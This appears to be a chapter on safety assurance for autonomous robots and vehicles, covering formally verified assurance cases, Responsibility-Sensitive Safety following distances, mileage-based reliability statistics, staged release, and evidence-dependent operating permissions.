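Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, use two of the same tools, FDR and PRISM, for an imagined mission in a nuclear storage facility. A small wheeled robot visits four points in a fixed order and measures the radiation at each. A supervising program, the safety wrapper, puts the robot in one of three modes:

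- In Patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed.
- In Caution mode, which begins when radiation passes a first threshold, it drives slowly.
- In Emergency Retrieval mode, which begins at a second, higher threshold, it halts and waits for someone to recover it.

In the second and third modes, the wrapper ignores operator commands. In any mode, the mission ends if the battery runs too low.

The researchers wrote requirements for FDR to check on a RoboChart model. The wrapper must never deadlock, and the same inputs must always produce the same behaviour. The robot must visit the points in order, change speed as soon as the radiation level changes, and stay in Emergency Retrieval mode once it enters. For PRISM, they built a second model with chance events. On each move, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden zone. If it avoids that, it has an 8 per cent chance of meeting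 warning-level radiation and a 2 per cent chance of meeting a critical level. PRISM can then calculate the probability that the mission succeeds, or the expected number of exposures.

A plug-in then generates the argument as a GSN diagram. Whenever an engineer saves the file of PRISM properties, the plug-in reruns PRISM and produces a new diagram. The top goal is that the robot's model satisfies all the properties. Each property has its own goal below that, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution.

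People still have to link the FDR results to the case by hand and add notes on which claims need monitoring in service. The researchers describe the plug-in as responding to changes in the property file, so an engineer who raised the chance of critical radiation in the model would have to save the property file again, or the diagram would keep the old results. The researchers plan later work on monitoring the robot in service and updating the case after a modification.

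The generated argument corresponds to the proof in claim 4 of the warehouse robot's case. It shows that the model has certain properties, but a person has to explain why those properties make the mission safe. In Emergency Retrieval, for example, a proof can show that the robot halts when radiation becomes critical, but halting leaves it in the most dangerous part of the building. Whether that is a safe handover depends on who will fetch the robot and how.

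### Recording a doubt and settling it

Bloomfield and colleagues base their templates on Assurance 2.0, an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2020. In the templates, engineers build arguments from five standard kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing it with an equivalent one. Each step needs a side claim that justifies it. For example, if engineers divide "the robot is safe" into six claims, the side claim is that these six are enough.

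Engineers also look for defeaters, specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step, and draw them into the diagram. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a log in which the robot took 3.5 s to stop. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on a claim without showing that it is false. For example, engineers might discover that the clock used in the braking tests was unreliable.

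Engineers may answer a doubt with new evidence, show that it does not apply to this system, or reduce it and explain why the people responsible for the risk can accept what remains. They may also change the claim, for instance by restricting where the robot works. If none of these is possible, one option Bloomfield and colleagues list is not to deploy the system.

One of the nuclear robot's formulas gives a doubt to try this on. The claim is that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula that Abeywickrama and colleagues print for it is:

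P ≥ 1 [ eventually (warning radiation and Caution mode) ]

In words, it is certain that at some moment the radiation will be at warning level while the robot is in Caution mode.

The assurance case should record the doubt that the formula may not express the claim. An engineer can investigate this by looking for behaviours that the two treat differently. A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down at the tenth would satisfy the formula, so the formula is too permissive. It is also too strict, because a mission that meets no warning-level radiation violates it, although the wrapper has done nothing wrong. In the printed model, the chance of avoiding both the forbidden zone and raised radiation is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 on one move and 0.891⁴, or about 63 per cent, over four moves. Most missions therefore never meet a warning, and the formula is false for this model however well the wrapper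 works.

A closer translation would require that whenever the radiation reaches warning level in Patrol mode, the robot enters Caution mode before its next move. This formula is also false for the printed model, this time because the model treats moving and changing mode as separate steps and does not fix their order. The robot may therefore drive on at full speed before the wrapper reacts. An engineer would have to find out whether the real robot could do this or whether only the model allows it.

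One of the FDR requirements could settle the matter, since it allows no other event between a radiation reading and the matching speed command. The engineers could support the claim with that result, correct the PRISM formula, and record why the two models differ. Alternatively, if one more move at full speed would do no harm, the person responsible for the risk could accept the delay and sign a note explaining why.

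Such investigations could go on indefinitely. Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers may doubt the review that produced the list of doubts, and then need evidence about the reviewers. They advise against adding more detail than the risk warrants. Some safety engineers also try to quantify the remaining doubt, which raises further problems.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they start from the conclusion. A team that has to show its robot is safe will look for evidence of safety, and may stop when every claim has some. SCSC warns that this bias can reduce confidence in a case's conclusions. It warns particularly about claims that engineers write before they have any evidence, which can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" if the later tests are too narrow to disprove them.

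A related complaint is that a case can turn into paperwork. SCSC contrasts a case that people use for decisions throughout a system's life with one they produce to satisfy an obligation, and says the second kind encourages a "box-ticking" culture. Automation could make this worse. A program that fills every empty place in a diagram saves hours of copying, but it also produces a case that looks complete even for a mail robot that rarely finishes its round.

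There is little evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. Graydon and Holloway complain that nobody has measured the effect of software standards well, and the same complaint applies to assurance cases. Yan and colleagues measured the time their method takes and checked that every claim was linked to a result. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a wide audience received the templates well, and they left a trial on a specific vehicle for later. The nuclear mission is an illustration. These results show that engineers can build assurance cases, but not that people who read them make better decisions.

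A fairer test would resemble mutation testing. Researchers could plant faults in a set of cases, for example by deleting claim 3 from the warehouse robot's argument or swapping in the momentary-stop formula, and count how many of the faults reviewers find.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that independent review can correct the bias of the people who write them. An explicit argument gives a critic specific claims to challenge, which a collection of test reports does not. SCSC calls for critical review and a deliberate search for counter-evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They also held two workshops in 2020 at which experts, some from outside the company, looked for defeaters.

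The workshops produced a useful list of doubts about requirements, including that nobody can identify every hazardous event and that requirements engineers may know too little about machine learning. Every doubt fitted into the existing templates, which Bloomfield and colleagues take as some assurance that the structure is sound. This is weaker support than it seems, because experts who start from a template may look mainly for doubts that fit it.

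Review also works only if reviewers can examine the details behind the diagram. A reviewer who receives only the outline of the warehouse robot's case can confirm that claim 2 has evidence. The reviewer needs the formula, and time to look for behaviours it wrongly allows, to discover that it lets the robot creep. The reviewer also needs the authority to delay deployment, because otherwise the developer can record the doubt and deploy the robot anyway.

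## Deployment sufficiency: assumptions, field evidence and remaining doubt

Deployment sufficiency means that the evidence as a whole justifies a given use at an accepted level of risk. A proof supplies only part of that evidence. Even if a reviewer who can stop a release checks the whole assurance case and finds no fault in the specification or the proof, they must still decide whether the system may work among people.

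According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), an assurance case for an autonomous system must at least describe the system and its surroundings and establish how much trust the system needs. It must also show whether the system is trustworthy enough for a first deployment, and whether it will remain so as its environment and the threats to it change. Engineers cannot deduce how much risk people should accept, so Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one.

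### A proven following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with accompanying proofs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. Their aim is that a car following the rules should never cause an accident. They do not claim that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it.

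The simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, speeds up during that time, and then brakes no harder than it has to. The smallest safe distance is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_r is its minimum braking deceleration, and b_f is the front car's maximum braking deceleration. The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

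The proof is by induction over time. A crash can happen only while the gap is unsafe. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the rear car to react, brake and stop. If the rear car responds this way, it either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the result as a theorem in a case study of formal verification.

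Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 15 + 0.375 + 124.03 = 139.4 m to stop and the front car needs 56.25 m, so the safe distance is about 83 m. The table shows what happens if the cars brake at other rates but the rear car still keeps an 83 m gap.

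| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe distance | Worst-case impact speed from 83 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | No collision |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 125 m | 16 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 94 m | 9 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 139 m | 21 m/s |

The theorem holds in every row. A car with worn brakes that keeps the old distance of 83 m can hit the car in front at about 57 km/h, because that distance was calculated for a car with better brakes.

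### Who chooses the numbers

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined these parameters with support from Intel, whose test fleet was using RSS. The rear car's braking depends on its tyres, its brake temperature, the slope, and how sharply it is turning. Its computer has even less information about the car in front, whose owner may have fitted better brakes. Some events violate the assumptions outright. For example, a boulder that falls in front of the lead car can stop it faster than any brakes could.

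They also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still moving, because it compares only where they come to rest. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs much less room to stop. But the rear car gains 0.9 m on the front car while reacting and another 1.5 m before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 m. The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder, but the statement of the result omits this condition.

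If engineers chose the worst value for every parameter, the car would be of little use. Koopman and colleagues calculate that the safe following distance at 25 m/s ranges from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one with good grip. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set reasonable values.

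IEEE has taken up part of that task. Its standard IEEE 2846, *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), sets out a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users may reasonably behave, which developers have to take into account in models such as RSS. IEEE (2025) followed it with guidance on choosing values for these assumptions, updating them as a situation develops and checking the choice. One way to find values is from recorded driving, which *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) uses to derive limits for four scenarios. Such limits hold at a measured rate, so some drivers will exceed them.

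The standard makes developers state what they assume, so that a regulator can dispute it. It leaves much of the original criticism standing:

- Errors in what the car perceives are outside its scope.
- It covers only a minimum of assumptions about movement. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that regulators or manufacturers have to refine them, and that the standard leaves open how the operational design domain should affect them.
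- It contains no procedure for testing whether a vehicle conforms, and *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that vehicles that do conform may still be unsafe together.

For example, one manufacturer might assume that cars in front brake at up to 8 m/s², while another sells a car that brakes at 10 m/s². Each car could satisfy its own safety model, but the first could still run into the second.

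Another approach is to vary the parameters with the conditions. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as dry level motorway or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. Each proof holds within its region, but it remains uncertain whether the car has identified the right region. If it mistakes ice for a wet road, it will use a safe distance proved for different conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to adapt the limits to the scene.

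### Miles without a death

Field evidence can support a claim about safety without a proof, but it takes a great deal of driving. Suppose that fatal accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need enough miles that a car with that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through them without a death. With α for that chance:

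e^(−λn) = α, so n = ln(1/α) / λ

For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the test must last three times as long as the average interval between failures. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate used in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the formula gives the paper's figure of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

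Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that only 30 million miles are needed for the same purpose. They assume one death per million hours at 30 mph, about three times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and require only the average distance between deaths at that rate. A car with that death rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Their own target is a thousand times stricter, at one death per billion hours, because they expect society to demand much more of machines. Meeting it takes 30 billion miles by their method, or 90 billion for 95 per cent confidence.

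The same formula applies to warehouse robots. Twenty robots that each work 16 hours a day accumulate 320 hours daily. They would have to run for more than two and a half years without a dangerous failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that such failures happen less than once per 100,000 hours, the limit for the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. Showing that they meet the limit for the highest level would take over 2,500 years.

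These totals also assume that the test resembles real use and that the system stays the same throughout. Miles driven on empty roads are weak evidence of safety on crowded ones. Even a large dataset can have too few examples of the events that matter. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) lists seven changes of state in its model that never occurred in the data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count has to start again if programmers alter one line of the planning software, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure.

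Simulation is faster, but someone has to show that the simulator is realistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a simulator that accurately predicts the accident rate of one version of a driving system. A new version might occasionally make an odd movement that confuses human drivers, and if the simulator does not model that confusion, it may mispredict the new version's accident rate despite its earlier accuracy. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that some requirements for the robotic arm that grasps space debris appeared satisfied in simulation but ran up against the limits of the physical hardware.

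### What a proof adds to testing

A proof supports a claim about the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in operation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use this probability in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Proof and careful development can raise it without millions of miles of driving.

Their method suits designs such as the Simplex architecture, with a complex controller A and a simple backup B. Engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure rates, because a situation that defeats A, such as fog, may well defeat B too. Imperfection is different, because B's design either contains a fault or does not, whatever situation arises. If both values are known, then:

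P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails in one encounter in 1,000 and B has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail in a given encounter is at most one in a million. In practice, engineers are unsure of both values and must allow for mistakes that affect both estimates, such as misreading the same requirement.

B is perfect only if its specification is right and B obeys it. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor puts the chance that the specification is wrong at 1 in 100 and the chance that the proof is wrong at 1 in 10,000. The assessor's total doubt about B's perfection is then at most 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101.

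| Chance that the specification is wrong | Chance that the proof is wrong | Total doubt, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01% |
| 1 in 100 | None | 1.00% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.51% |

Halving the doubt about the specification nearly halves the total, but removing all doubt about the proof hardly changes it. An assessor who considered only the proof would put the chance of both controllers failing at one in ten million encounters, but these values support a limit of only about one in 100,000. Nobody has measured such values for a real specification, and 1 in 100 may be optimistic, given how many machine-written specifications were wrong in Dai and colleagues' tests.

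Testing can reduce the remaining doubt about a fault if the fault would cause failures often enough. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the system contains a fault that would cause one collision per 100,000 hours. After 300,000 hours without a collision, that chance drops to about 1 in 2,000. If the fault would cause one collision per ten million hours, the same test only lowers the chance to 0.97 per cent. A strong case that the system is free of faults is therefore most valuable for faults that rarely cause failures, because even long tests are unlikely to reveal them.

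Mobileye's published plan for meeting its target of one death per billion hours combines proof and testing differently. RSS covers the driving decisions, and tests on recorded data cover the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough, because at least two independent subsystems detect every object. That figure is consistent with the target if each subsystem makes a fatal error in at most one hour in 31,600, since two independent subsystems would then both do so in at most about one hour in a billion. Confirming each subsystem's rate takes about 95,000 hours by the exposure formula.

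The plan depends almost entirely on the two subsystems' errors being independent. If just 1 per cent of one subsystem's errors coincide with an error in the other, for example because low sun affects both, the joint error rate is about one in three million hours, more than 300 times the target. Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent and, where possible, to use experimental data on how often they coincide. Measuring such rare coincidences directly would require the billions of hours of testing that the plan was meant to avoid.

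### Restricted and staged release

If the evidence is too weak for full deployment, engineers can release the system for a narrower use. The warehouse robot could start in one aisle at 0.5 m/s, from which it stops within 0.4 m on a dry floor. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars might similarly begin below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions. At that speed they can stop quickly, and collisions with pedestrians are seldom fatal. Engineers would then allow higher speeds in particular conditions as they validated each one.

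Completing one stage without a failure does not by itself justify a larger next stage. After n hours without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n per hour at 95 per cent confidence, so a next stage of m hours could bring 3m/n failures on average. That means up to three failures if the next stage has the same number of hours, and up to thirty if a growing fleet drives ten times as many. Because field evidence alone always lags behind expansion, the early stages need another justification, such as speeds low enough that failures do little harm or a proof that covers the dangerous cases.

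Staged release lets engineers test assumptions much faster than they could count accidents. Each time a car brakes hard, its log records whether the brakes achieved 4 m/s². If 30,000 such stops all reach 4 m/s², engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one hard stop in 10,000 falls short in similar conditions. A single hard stop at 3 m/s² refutes the assumption that the car always achieves 4, probably before anyone has been hurt. The car can then double its safety margins while somebody inspects the brakes.

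To make use of this, the software has to report broken assumptions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful result as a fact. They also treat specifications as versioned documents that change with the model, its training data, the operational domain and operational evidence.

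A change to any of these can invalidate the permission to operate, even if the program stays the same. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls the faulty configuration file that the security company CrowdStrike distributed in July 2024. The company had validated its code months earlier, but the new data crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to restart many of them by hand.

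For the warehouse robot, the engineers could agree in advance what each change does to its permission:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Permission until engineers replace it |
|---|---|---|
| New tyres | Braking tests, and every distance based on them | Low speed only |
| New planning software | The proof about the old version, and its hours without a collision | Aisles closed to staff |
| Forklifts start using an aisle | The hazard analysis for that aisle | None in that aisle |
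| New map file | Tests of routes and stopping places | The old map, if the warehouse has not changed |

### What UL 4600 and the UN rules ask for

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, uses an assurance case to support the release decision. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a non-prescriptive framework of evidence-based arguments, which also covers fallback performance. The standard requires developers to monitor indicators, such as the braking figures above, to check whether the claims in the case still hold after release. It sets no threshold for acceptable safety, so a developer who follows it may still have to persuade someone that the remaining risk is acceptable.

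The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a general regulation for automated driving systems. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The draft general regulation combines a safety case, tests, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports from vehicles in service. Like UL 4600, it requires the manufacturer to keep demonstrating safety after approval.

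### Specifications that admit doubt

Shaw argued in a July 2026 keynote that engineers should stop expecting specifications to be complete, because people leave out what they take for granted, designers rarely write down their reasons, and needs change. She proposes judging software by how confident people can be that it is fit for its purpose, and replacing the traditional specification with what she calls a credential. Each entry in a credential has an attribute, a value, a credibility and a provenance, which records where the value came from.

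A credential for the car that follows at 83 m might contain these entries:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking of this car | At least 4 m/s² | High on dry roads, low on wet ones | Track tests |
| Braking of the car in front | At most 8 m/s² | Medium | Recorded traffic |
| Safe distance at 30 m/s | 83 m | High, if the two braking values are right | Proof |

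This format makes it harder to quote the 83 m without the braking figures behind it. If a later test finds braking of only 3 m/s², engineers can use the provenance to see which other entries need correction. Shaw leaves open how engineers should choose methods that give them the confidence they need, and proposes a catalogue of assurance techniques as a first step.

Shaw accepts imperfect software partly for economic reasons, since finding and repairing a fault sometimes costs less than preventing it. This reasoning holds when people can undo the damage. A robot can retrieve a box it delivered to the wrong shelf, but repairing the robot cannot reverse a death. Shaw allows for this by requiring more confidence as the consequences grow and as people become less likely to notice a problem and intervene. For irreversible harm, though, each critical entry has to meet this requirement separately,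 because well-supported entries about navigation cannot make up for a doubtful one about the brakes.

### Authority that depends on the evidence

In *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, Britto (2026) proposes tying the authority of software-writing AI agents to the current evidence and the consequences of an error. When the evidence is weak, an agent might be allowed to prepare a change but not to merge it into the shared code. With stronger evidence, it could merge the change, but a person would still approve deployment. If some of the evidence became invalid, the agent's authority would shrink automatically. Britto presents the design as a hypothesis that nobody has yet implemented.

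He also warns that code, specifications and tests written by the same family of models may share mistakes, so an automatic system that counted them as independent support would grant too much authority.

The idea carries over to the warehouse robot, which could be given permission to drive faster and lose it when an assumption fails. But the warehouse can withdraw that permission only after detecting the failure, which may be too late to prevent an injury. Suppose water spreads across the floor at nine o'clock and the monitoring system detects it at ten. If 20 robots each meet 30 people an hour, they will have had 600 encounters while relying on evidence that no longer applied. If one such encounter in 1,000 ends in an injury, the chance of at least one injury in that hour is about 45 per cent.

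For actions that could cause irreversible harm, it is safer to let permission expire unless fresh evidence renews it. For example, the robots might be allowed to drive at full speed only while their latest measurement of the floor's grip is less than a minute old. If the measurements stop, the robots slow down, even though nobody has found anything wrong. Each time the floor gets wet, they then rely on outdated evidence for at most one minute, which means about ten encounters and a 1 per cent chance of an injury. Someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable or whether the robots should always drive slowly.
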